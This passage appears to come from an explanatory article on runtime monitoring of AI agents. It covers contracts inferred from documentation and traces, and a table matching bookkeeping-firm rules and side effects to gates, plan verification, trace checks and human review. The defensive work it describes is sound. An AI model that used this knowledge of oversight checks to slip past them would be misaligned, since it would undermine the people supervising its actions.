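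The researchers used the contracts to decide which tool an agent should see next. When the contracts came from documentation alone, Claude Opus 4.8's choices included the correct tool in 84.1% of 283 steps. Adding traces raised this to 100%. The traces came from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, which probably made a perfect score easier to reach.

Real traces may also leave out rare behaviour. A thousand traces from suppliers who bill in euros wouldn't show that `read_invoice` returns amounts in pounds for British suppliers. So the firm should treat an inferred contract as a draft and compare it with each new result, as Soteria's monitor does.

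### Which check suits which rule

The table applies these points to the bookkeeping firm. A gate is the main check for rule A because it works even when the assistant has no plan or ignores the one it has. For side effects, the choice of check depends mostly on how long the firm has to repair a mistake. Human review is justified only for the few calls that are both risky and hard to undo.

| Rule or side effect | Suitable check | Reason |
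|---|---|---|
| Rule A: approval before large payments | gate, plus plan verification if there is a plan | the gate stops every breach, and the verifier finds the fault before it interrupts a run |
| Rule B: a receipt after every payment | plan verification, then a trace check for missing receipts | a gate can't make the assistant send a receipt, but the firm can send a missing one later |
| Rule C: mail independent of other clients' invoices | analysis of data flow in the plan, or a gate that limits each run to one client | one trace can't show the dependence |
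| No outside effect, such as reading an invoice | trace check | there is nothing to undo, provided the call can't send data out |
| Reversible, such as a draft payment | trace check before the bank sends the payment | the firm can still delete the draft |
| Compensable, such as a payment the supplier would refund | gate with a spending limit, then a prompt trace check | each refund costs something, and the supplier may not always agree |
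| Irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a ledger | gate with human review, plus plan verification if there is a plan | a later check can't bring the ledger back |
| Disclosure, such as mail to a client | gate, or a delay long enough to check the trace before sending | nobody can make the recipient forget the message |
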